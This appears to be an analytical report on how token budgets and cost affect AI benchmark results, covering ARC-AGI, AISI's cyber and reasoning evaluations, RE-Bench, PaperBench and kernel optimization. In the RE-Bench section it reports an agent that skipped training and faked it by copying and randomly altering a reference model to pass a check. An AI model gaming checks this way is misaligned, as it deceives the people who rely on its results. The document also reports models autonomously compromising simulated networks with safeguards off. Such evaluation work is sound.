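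At high effort, o3 often timed out or returned nothing. It answered 37 of the 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off the leaderboard because the tasks o3 finished first tended to be the easy ones. If the missing answers count as wrong, the score is about 30%, lower than at either cheaper setting. On tasks that o3 solved at both medium and high effort, it used more tokens at high effort to reach the same answer.

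The largest difference in cost was between two models with similar scores. The Decoder reports that o4-mini reached 21% on ARC-AGI-1 for about five cents a task, while o1-pro needed about eleven dollars, roughly 220 times as much, for a comparable result.

By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1, slightly above o3-preview's best semi-private result. OpenAI put its cost at roughly 1/390 of o3-preview's, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. This fits the $4,560 estimate for o3-preview, which would make GPT-5.2 Pro's cost about $12 per task. The cost reduction would be about 2,900-fold using the o1-pro price and about 290-fold using the original price. Any estimate of how fast AI is getting cheaper that starts from o3-preview therefore depends on which of these prices it uses.

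### Spending limits in the contest and on the leaderboard

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. At least two people without special training had solved each of its tasks, and The Decoder reports a human average of 60%. The spending limit for display on the public leaderboard is $10,000 per system. The limit for contest entries is $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task, according to a June 2026 copy of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

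The winning team in 2025, NVARC, scored 24% at $0.20 per task. Chollet and colleagues also verified a commercial model, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% at $0.81 per task. The company Poetiq then put Gemini 3 Pro into a scaffold that repeatedly checks and improves its answers, which raised the score to 54% and the cost to $31 per task. Each additional task solved with the scaffold therefore cost about $131, compared with an average of $2.61 per task solved without it.

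Extra reasoning is sometimes wasted. Chollet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens on one ARC-AGI-1 task, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues thought that closing the remaining accuracy gap on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 was mostly a matter of engineering, but that closing the cost gap required fundamental science and new ideas. Contestants closed much of the cost gap within the year. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks and that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

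If Chen's system kept to the limit of $50 for 120 tasks, it scored far higher than Poetiq's scaffold at about a seventieth of the cost per task. But a contest entry is built for one kind of puzzle, while Gemini 3 Pro is a general model that can also write a letter or fix a program. The result shows that cheap, accurate solutions to ARC-AGI-2 exist, but not that general models have become that efficient. It also leaves open whether the winners needed new ideas or better engineering.

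### How ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small games. There are 135 of them, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but it is not told the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by acting.

The score now measures efficiency by comparing the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number a person takes when playing for the first time. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes the scoring. An agent gets 100% if it finishes every level of every game in no more actions than the human baseline. At launch, the formula squared the ratio of human to agent actions, so an agent that took 100 actions where the baseline was 10 earned 1% for the level.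 An agent could therefore finish levels and still score near zero if it used many more actions than the baseline.

Only actions count toward the score, however, so an agent can write a million tokens between two moves without lowering it. ARC Prize reports the cost in dollars separately.

Zeng and colleagues give a best verified score of 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July, the latter by GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for a newer model in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long records.

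| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

These costs fall as effort rises, whereas o3's costs rose. An agent that reasons more before each move finishes a game in fewer moves, so it makes fewer calls to the model. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 24 points more at maximum effort than at medium effort and cost 46% less.

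The scaffold mattered even more. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none. It also reports that, across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that the model solved in both scaffolds, the model used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI credited retained reasoning and condensed records with improving GPT-5.6 Sol's scores and efficiency.

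This makes some popular comparisons invalid. Constantin points out that many reports, including one in the same publication, compare GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only GPT-6 Astra had the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

The September 2026 copy of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still has a note that only systems costing less than $10,000 appear. ARC Prize lists GPT-6 Astra anyway, though every run of that model in the table cost more. Enforcing the limit would have hidden the best results on the benchmark, but without enforcement, readers can no longer assume that every listed system cost less than $10,000.

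By December, the leading scores had risen again. Faisal reports a score of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in the Standard harness, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon at 49.8%. With a provider adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. The adapters narrowed the gap between these two models from about 20 points to 2.5.

### Is efficiency part of intelligence?

ARC Prize treats cost as part of measuring intelligence, as well as a practical matter. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and states on its leaderboard that true intelligence means solving problems with minimal resources. The definition goes back to 2019, when Chollet described general intelligence as acquiring new skills efficiently and solving problems the system was not prepared for.

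The best argument for this view comes from brute-force search. A program that tries possible rules until one fits can solve up to half of ARC-AGI-1, but few people would call it half as intelligent as a person who solves nearly everything after looking at three examples. Its score reflects the size of the search. Without some limit on resources, we can't use scores on such a test to distinguish search from understanding. That is a good reason to control for cost, but it concerns measurement, so someone who rejects Chollet's definition can accept it too.

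This definition of intelligence concerns how much experience a system needs to learn something new, which the dollar cost of a task does not measure. Pricing changes sharply raised o3-preview's cost per task in March 2025 and reversed most of the increase in December, although the model had generated no new tokens. If dollars per task were part of intelligence, these changes would have made the model far less intelligent and then restored most of what it had lost.

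The cost per task also leaves out a model's earlier training. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch on the benchmark's own puzzles. It solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks for 67 cents, which covered an hour and a half of computing, including the training. At $80 per million tokens, the low-compute version of o3-preview solved 82.8% of the public tasks for about $8,900, excluding training. Vakde aimed for sample efficiency, or learning from few examples, which is much closer to Chollet's definition than the price of an answer is. Vakde's result is on public tasks, though, where a developer can adjust a system after seeing how it does.

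ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, which is an improvement because the count measures how much an agent has to try before it understands a game and does not depend on prices. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, and R&D World reports that it averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level. ARC Prize still does not regard even a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the games are bounded and predictable.

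GPT-6 Astra still cost more per game than human testers. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. They attempted about nine games per session, so an attempt cost at most about $18. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 and did not cover all 135 games, so it cost more than $139 per game, over seven times as much as a human attempt. A cut in OpenAI's prices could close this gap without any change in how the model learns.

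## How the token budget changes a measured capability

ARC Prize's two o3-preview runs gave two points on a score-cost curve. AISI, a government body that tests AI models before and after release, has traced such curves over a wide range of budgets. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. They also used earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests with budgets of 50 and 100 million tokens, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

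### Three ways to let an agent keep working

The first technique was a larger token budget. The budget covers everything the model reads and writes, including the transcript it rereads in each round. An agent that reads 130,000 tokens per round uses 10 million in 77 rounds.

The second was to summarise the record of the run. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a long run can exceed that limit before the run uses up its budget. When the record passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold had the model summarise the earlier rounds and continue from the summary.

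The third let the agent submit up to 999 answers in one run. In one condition, the agent learned after each answer whether it was correct, and the run ended at the first correct answer. In the other, the agent learned only that the scaffold had saved its answer. A separate model stopped any run in which the agent gave three equivalent answers in a row.

Repeated submission raised scores on all five benchmarks. The gain over the first answer ranged from 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Such feedback is realistic for a programmer with a test suite, but not for someone asking a question that nobody has answered.

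Even without feedback, the scoring is somewhat lenient, because a run counts as a success if any of its answers was correct. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

### How much a larger budget adds

The table compares the tested budgets with those other evaluators typically use. Where the typical budget is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range.

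| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

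The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, so a single problem is worth 8 points.

In its own summary of this research, AISI reports a much larger figure for software, with performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rising by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. It also reports a rise of about 22% on mathematics and academic tasks, where the budget stopped at 5 million. The software figures differ because they start from different budgets. Most of the improvement on TerminalBench evidently comes before 7.3 million tokens, so an evaluator who stops at 1 million misses a lot of it.

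The researchers drew each curve by recording when a long run first reached its final score. The low end therefore shows what an agent had achieved early in a long run. An agent that knew it had only 1 million tokens might have worked differently.

About 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks were solved only in runs of more than 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. All ten models tested on these tasks were still improving at 50 million. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the company Irregular, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, so each further point took more additional tokens than the last.

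On HealthBench, the clearest exception, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and a budget 625 times as large added almost nothing to their scores. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and an agent has no such check in a medical conversation. McFadyen and colleagues caution that their scaffold or the model that graded the answers may also be responsible for the plateau.

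Newer models generally solved more tasks, and solved them more reliably, but they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. A newer model with a higher average score can therefore be worse at the task a user cares about.

### One long run or several short ones

An operator with 10 million tokens can use them for one run or for ten runs of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options at the largest budget for each benchmark. The score for ten runs is the share of tasks that at least one of them solved.

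| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs start to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |

Short runs help only if each one is long enough to make progress on the task. A few thousand tokens are enough to answer a medical question, but an agent fixing software needs more because it must first read the code. The two largest gains are the hardest to use in practice, because they come on the benchmarks where the user has no automatic way to pick the best of the ten answers.

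Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models solved more with one long run than with ten short ones.

Much longer runs may reverse this. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or making a program faster. An automatic grader scored every solution, so the researchers could track progress throughout a run.

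They converted the scores to Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means winning 10 of every 11 comparisons. If someone makes n + m independent attempts at the same skill level, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the n beats the best of the m with odds of n to m. Making ten times as many attempts and keeping the best therefore always adds 400 points. An agent that gains less than this from ten times as many tokens in a single run would do better to spend them on separate attempts.

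The agents often beat this standard early in a run and fell below it later. On one packing problem, the agent Kimi Code fell below it after 38 million tokens. Liu and colleagues then split 100 million tokens across different numbers of runs. Three runs beat one long run by 264 points, equivalent to winning 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short runs by 355 points. The runs in AISI's main experiment stopped at 30 million tokens or less, which may be too early to see this effect.

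In one contest that Liu and colleagues reproduced, agents improved quickly and then levelled off, while the ten best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them. The researchers suggest that agents slow down because they commit to an approach early and then have difficulty abandoning it. The comparison is by elapsed time and does not account for either side's cost.

### Human working time and tokens

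AISI also compared the time a task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any tested agent needed to solve it. The data cover 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The relationship is a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if the exponent b is 1, and five times as many if b is 0.7. The data scatter widely around the trend and exclude tasks that no agent solved. If agents failed some of those tasks for lack of tokens, the true value of b may be higher.

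As a rough guide, AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. The increase from an hour to a week is larger than the power law implies. If an hour-long task takes 5 million tokens, the power law predicts that a 40-hour task should take between 66 million and 200 million. AISI does cite one case near its estimate for a week's work. In a test called MirrorCode, a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild software that would have taken an engineer weeks.

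*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found a similar pattern on Project Euler's mathematical programming problems. The number of tokens needed for a correct answer grew more slowly than human solving time. But the chance of success fell exponentially with human solving time, reaching 50% on problems that take people a few hours, so the models were limited mainly by reliability rather than by the tokens needed for a success.

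A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could complete the task with a larger budget.

### Why the budget changes the measured rate of progress

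AISI summarises its cybersecurity results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. The usual threshold is 50%. To estimate the horizon at a given token budget, AISI counts only successes within that budget. For the best current models, the horizon was about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours at 50 million.

That is a sevenfold increase for 20 times the tokens. If tokens were the only limit, the power law would predict at least a twentyfold increase, so the models must also fail long tasks for other reasons. This fits the Project Euler result.

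For models released over the past year, the horizon also grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. Newer models make better use of a large budget, so a low limit holds them back more than it does older ones.

Suppose an older model has a horizon of 30 minutes at the small budget and 90 minutes at the large one, while the newer model has horizons of 2 hours and 14 hours. Progress between the same two models is then fourfold (two doublings) at the small budget and just over ninefold (3.2 doublings) at the large one, so the trend is about 60% steeper at the large budget.

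AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, using 2.5 million tokens per task. A trend 60% steeper would double about every 2.9 months, though this is only an illustration because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period than the newer comparison. The two rates are equally correct, since the first describes progress with a small token budget and the second describes progress with a large one.

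### What large budgets cost in cybersecurity

AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Testing is expensive mainly because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and many repeats.

For a 100-million-token run on a simulated network, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives these costs at the developers' advertised prices:

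| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models that anyone can download and run, were each cheaper than an Opus model on short tasks that both models always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures leave out the harder tasks that only one model could solve.

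In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
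|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The headline figures of about five hours and $50 describe GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. All these costs cover model usage only.

The network had stronger defences than The Last Ones, and AISI had not planted a way in. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that no security team was watching the network or responding, and that it was smaller than most company networks. It adds that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, although it did not give them login details. The $168 is therefore the price of compromising a network from a favourable starting point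 when it has automated security controls but nobody responding to the attack, and the price against an alert security team is unknown.

### The case for reporting curves

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (mid-2026) that performance increasingly depends on test-time compute. Longer reasoning, better scaffolds and teams of agents all let a model turn more computation into better results. A single score hides this dependence, along with some trends that matter for safety. Brown therefore wants evaluators to plot performance against compute, and wants companies' preparedness frameworks, their rules for handling dangerous capabilities, to account for realistic high-compute use.

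In AISI's comparison of open and closed models, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. An evaluator who stopped the test at step 11 would have scored the two models as equal.

Readers often cannot tell which point on the curve a score represents. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for the five main benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token budget and 57 gave no limit on cost.

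The far end of a curve sometimes covers runs that few people would pay for. On SWE-Bench Pro, another 14 million tokens per run raised the score by 0.3 points, and o3-preview's high-compute run cost about $38,000 for each additional puzzle it solved. A buyer can reasonably ignore results like these.

In *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley (2026) raised a similar doubt about cybersecurity in April. Opus 4.6's best run on The Last Ones cost about $80 and took around 10 hours, but finished only 22 of the 32 steps. Bowley equated those steps with less than half of the human working time. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete all 32, cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6.

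A full run would cost five times $85, or $425, which was still modest for the result. In later tests, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. If every run uses its whole budget and a similar mix of tokens, each success costs about $700, or about $35 for each of the 20 hours an expert would need. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was completing a harder network for $168.

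The objection is a reason to put dollars on the horizontal axis, so that readers can stop at the budget relevant to them, but it does not justify leaving out the expensive part of the plot. As token prices fall, more people can also afford that part.

A buyer can use the same curve to find the budget with the lowest cost per success. AISI and Irregular found that this cost first falls as the budget grows, because very short runs rarely succeed. It later rises, because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. This minimum is a sensible budget for a buyer, but a risk assessor can learn little from it about an attacker who needs only one success and can afford to waste money.

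### When the curve is still rising at the cut-off

A score that is still rising when the token budget runs out is only a lower bound, so it can show that a model has a dangerous capability but not that the model lacks one.

The slope at the cut-off indicates how much might be missing. McFadyen and colleagues calculate it from the last doubling of the budget:

slope = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

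This gives the points gained per tenfold increase in tokens at the current rate. They treat anything below 1 point as weak growth.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. If the success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, it gains about 18 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a company's safety rules require stronger safeguards at 50%. The model would reach that threshold at about 660 million tokens, or 13 times the tested budget. Thirteen times the cost of AISI's most expensive 50-million-token run is still less than $800. An assessor who reports only that the model scored below the threshold therefore tells the company very little about what an attacker could do with $800.

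The extrapolation could be wrong in either direction. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested gained less and less as their runs grew longer, so the model might never reach 50%. Or several short runs might reach 50% with fewer tokens than the extrapolation implies. If every 2-million-token attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 25 attempts use the same 50 million tokens and succeed at least once 72% of the time. Only repeated runs on each task can show whether the attempts are independent.

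Until then, the assessor should not rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, and should either test at a larger budget or recommend safeguards as if it had. The assessor should attach a price to any reassurance, such as "we found no success for less than $60 per attempt", and compare that price with what a plausible attacker could spend, which depends on whether the attacker is an amateur or a government.

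A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but only for the scaffold and methods tested. On The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5's curve levelled off because the model could get no further, while Mythos Preview's levelled off after the model had completed most of the steps. AISI is now trying to define minimum informative budgets by checking when extra compute stops enabling a model to solve new tasks. It is also working on ways to forecast results at larger budgets from runs at smaller ones.

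GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, but AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. That caveat doesn't apply to the Astra models' successes, because a larger budget could not undo them.

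## RE-Bench: agents and research engineers on equal budgets

AISI's tests measure how much agents gain from a larger budget, but not what people would achieve with the same resources. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that METR released in November 2024, measures both for AI research. It has seven environments, each a machine-learning engineering problem with its own code and scoring. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, and METR ran agents on the same problems. The agents used models from 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, so their scores are out of date. The design is still useful because few studies have measured both people and agents at several budgets.

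### Speeding up a training script

In one environment, Optimize LLM Foundry, the task is to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it does. Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on new data. The original script takes 300 seconds and METR's own solution takes 94, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026).

METR gives the starting code a score of 0 and its own reference solution a score of 1, so a participant who beats the reference solution scores above 1. Neev Parikh of METR explains the scale in The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a December 2024 interview. A task's designer usually spent a few days to a week on the reference solution. METR deliberately left room for some easy improvements in the starting code, so the first half of the scale takes less work than the second.

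A test checks that the finished model's weights are close to those the original script would produce. One agent exploited this test by skipping the training. It planned to copy the already trained reference model and change a few weights at random to simulate training. Parikh called this cheating. Somebody has to look for such solutions, and the price of an agent's run does not include that work.

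### How METR matched people and agents

The agents and the human experts got the same environment, hardware and number of hours. The humans could search the internet and use AI assistants, so the human results are for experts with access to the AI tools of 2024.

METR matched hours because that was simpler than matching dollars. Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that a comparison in dollars should let each side choose how much to spend on labour and how much on computing. An hour of an agent's work costs much less than an hour of a person's, so the best mix is different for agents and people.

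An agent with a total budget of eight hours could make one eight-hour run, four two-hour runs or sixteen half-hour runs. METR reset the environment after each run and kept the best score. Short runs worked much better than a single long one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with half an hour per run and o1-preview with two hours.

No expert worked for more than eight hours on an attempt, so the human result at 32 hours is the best of four attempts by different people. METR repeatedly drew attempts at random from those on the same task, kept the best score in each draw, and averaged those scores.

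Suppose six experts score 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Their average is 0.5, but the better of two experts drawn at random scores 0.73 on average, and the best of four scores 0.92. The human curve would rise from 0.5 at 8 hours to 0.92 at 32 hours even though no expert worked longer than 8 hours. RE-Bench's human curve therefore measures what experts gain from more time only up to 8 hours, and after that it measures how much experts differ from one another.

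### Where the curves cross

| Total time per environment | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents score 4 times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts score slightly higher than the best agents |
| 32 hours | The experts score twice as high as the best agents |

The experts overtake the agents between two and eight hours, probably nearer to eight. The agents' fourfold lead at two hours is smaller than it sounds, because the experts had barely begun to score by then. After eight hours, 82% of expert attempts had scored above zero and 24% had matched or beaten the reference solution.

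Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. o1-preview produced a better solution than any of the experts on the task of optimizing a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics chip (GPU).

### Matching dollars instead of hours

An eight-hour agent run used 29 million input tokens and half a million output tokens on average, and cost $123. AI CERTs gives the average pay for an expert's attempt as $1,855. The interview transcript gives $855, but it also gives a 15 to 1 ratio of expert to agent cost, which fits only the higher figure.

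One expert's pay would therefore buy 15 agent runs, or about 121 hours of agent time. Parikh said that agents given 64 hours came close to the experts' eight-hour score but didn't quite reach it. Those 64 hours cost about $984, roughly half of the expert's pay. The agents' scores were still rising slowly, so agents and experts would have been about level at the expert's full pay of $1,855. When METR gave both the same number of hours, the experts were already ahead at eight hours.

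The experts would probably have won at a larger budget. Four expert attempts cost $7,420, which would buy about 480 hours of agent time, but METR's curves stop at 64 hours. The best agents' scores rose from about 0.2 at half an hour to about 0.6 at 64 hours, roughly 0.06 for each doubling of time. At that rate, three more doublings would bring them to just under 0.8, while the best of four experts scored around 1.1. By this rough estimate, the expenditure horizon, where people overtake the agents, was between $1,900 and $7,400.

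These figures cover only tokens and pay. The tasks use up to six H100 chips, and the interviewer assumed a price of $2 per chip per hour. Adding the chips raises both sides' costs by the same amount:

| Hardware counted | Expert, 8 hours | Agent, 8 hours | Agent time for the price of one expert attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,855 | $123 | 121 hours |
| One H100 | $1,871 | $139 | 108 hours |
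| Six H100s | $1,951 | $219 | 71 hours |

On a six-chip task, hardware takes away about two-fifths of the extra agent time that a comparison of labour costs seems to offer. The loss is greater on research that needs more computing, where every additional attempt is expensive. (A later test, TasteVal, gives both sides the same computing for experiments.)

### What could bias the comparison

METR matched each expert to a task that suited their experience, but the code was new to them. They spent much of the first two hours reading it and looking up methods, while agents often had something running within 15 minutes. An engineer who already works on the code would not need most of that time. The agents' early lead is therefore better evidence of how they compare with a contractor hired for an afternoon than with an engineer already on the team.

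RE-Bench also suits best-of-k unusually well because participants can check their score on most tasks as they work, and METR can wipe the environment and start again. Parikh pointed out that much real work has no exact score or involves mistakes that are hard to reverse. In one of the seven tasks, the Scaling Law Experiment, participants can't see their score as they predict the best settings for a large model from experiments on small ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses the average of all runs on this task, since an agent could not have known which run was best.

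The recruited experts probably scored lower than the best people in the field would have. They came from graduate programmes, METR's job applicants and its professional contacts, and the professional contacts did best. Parikh expected top engineers from AI companies to score substantially higher. But METR had also put limited effort into the agents' scaffolds and expected better ones to raise the agents' scores a lot. These biases work in opposite directions and there is no reliable estimate of either, so the exact crossing point is less certain than the finding that experts gained more from additional hours.

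### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found a similar crossing on longer work. Agents had to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. A language model graded their work as passing or failing each of the 8,316 requirements in a rubric. The best agent in the main test, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%.

Eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning worked on four of the papers, with three attempts at each. OpenAI's o1 led at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the humans were ahead after 24 hours. On the three papers with 48 hours of human work, the humans scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%.

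The design favours the humans. The human score follows the best of three attempts, while the o1 score is an average over three runs. After a week, the researchers let only the best of the three participants continue, so a "48-hour" result also required the work of two other people. But the hours include time when experiments ran unattended, which makes the humans look slower than they were.

A 12-hour run of o1 cost about $400 in API charges, or $33 an hour. Extending the runs to 36 hours raised the average score over all 20 papers from 24.4% to 26.0%. At the same hourly rate, the extra 24 hours would cost about $800 per paper for a gain of 1.6 percentage points.

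Agents' scores on these papers have since improved. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), several agents score between 45% and 61% on one of them. The human score of 41.4% is an average over three papers, so these higher scores don't show that agents have overtaken people.

### What a faster GPU kernel costs

RE-Bench has only one task about writing kernels. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) covers about 220, most of them from KernelBench, an existing benchmark. Each task supplies working code, and the agent has to make it run faster on one H100 without changing its output.

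METR's agent ran eight attempts at a time. Whenever one finished, a new attempt started from one of the solutions so far, chosen according to speed. Most models got 300 attempts per task. With o3-mini, the code ran 1.81 times as fast on average, and taking the best solution from any model raised this to 2.01. The best solutions from the original KernelBench agents reached 1.05.

The original agents cost about $1 per task to run, and METR's cost up to $35. The larger budget doesn't explain the whole improvement, which METR attributes mostly to its scaffold and prompts. Building and testing the agent took about four engineer-weeks. At RE-Bench's rate of pay, that work would cost roughly $37,000, or $170 per task, more than it cost to run the agent. Using the agent on more code would lower the development cost per task.

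A faster kernel saves computing every time it runs, so the value of the work depends on how long the customer will use it. If an optimization costs C, computing costs p per hour and the code becomes S times as fast, the customer recovers the cost after

C / (p × (1 − 1/S)) hours of the original code's running time.

METR calculates that o3-mini's work pays for itself after 27 hours on an H100. At $2 an hour and a speedup of 1.81, this implies a cost of about $24 per task. METR notes that companies often pay human engineers thousands of dollars per kernel. If an engineer charges $2,000 and makes the code four times as fast, the work pays for itself after about 1,300 hours and becomes a better buy than the agent's after about 3,300. The agent is therefore the better choice for small projects, while a company that runs the same code on thousands of chips would save more by hiring the engineer.

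The engineer in this example is hypothetical because METR did not have people attempt the same tasks. The starting code was also simple and left plenty of room for improvement. METR found that its agents could not adapt FlashAttention 2, a leading kernel written by experts, to new requirements. It estimated that AI companies spend about five engineer-years on this kind of work for each new model design.

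### Later models on RE-Bench

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page collects pass-or-fail results from METR's published run logs:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

These figures are not on the same scale as the 2024 results, because a run that makes partial progress counts as a failure here. A run that gamed the scoring might count as a success. Even so, Opus 4.6 scores so high that the benchmark has little room left to distinguish between newer models.

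The same model can look quite different under best-of-k. Gemini 3 Pro has a success rate of 35% in the Stanford data. Google DeepMind gave it 16 two-hour attempts at each of five RE-Bench tasks, leaving out two that need internet access. Its average score was 1.04, slightly above the reference solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro later reached 1.27 in Deep Think mode. Both models had 32 hours of agent time per task.

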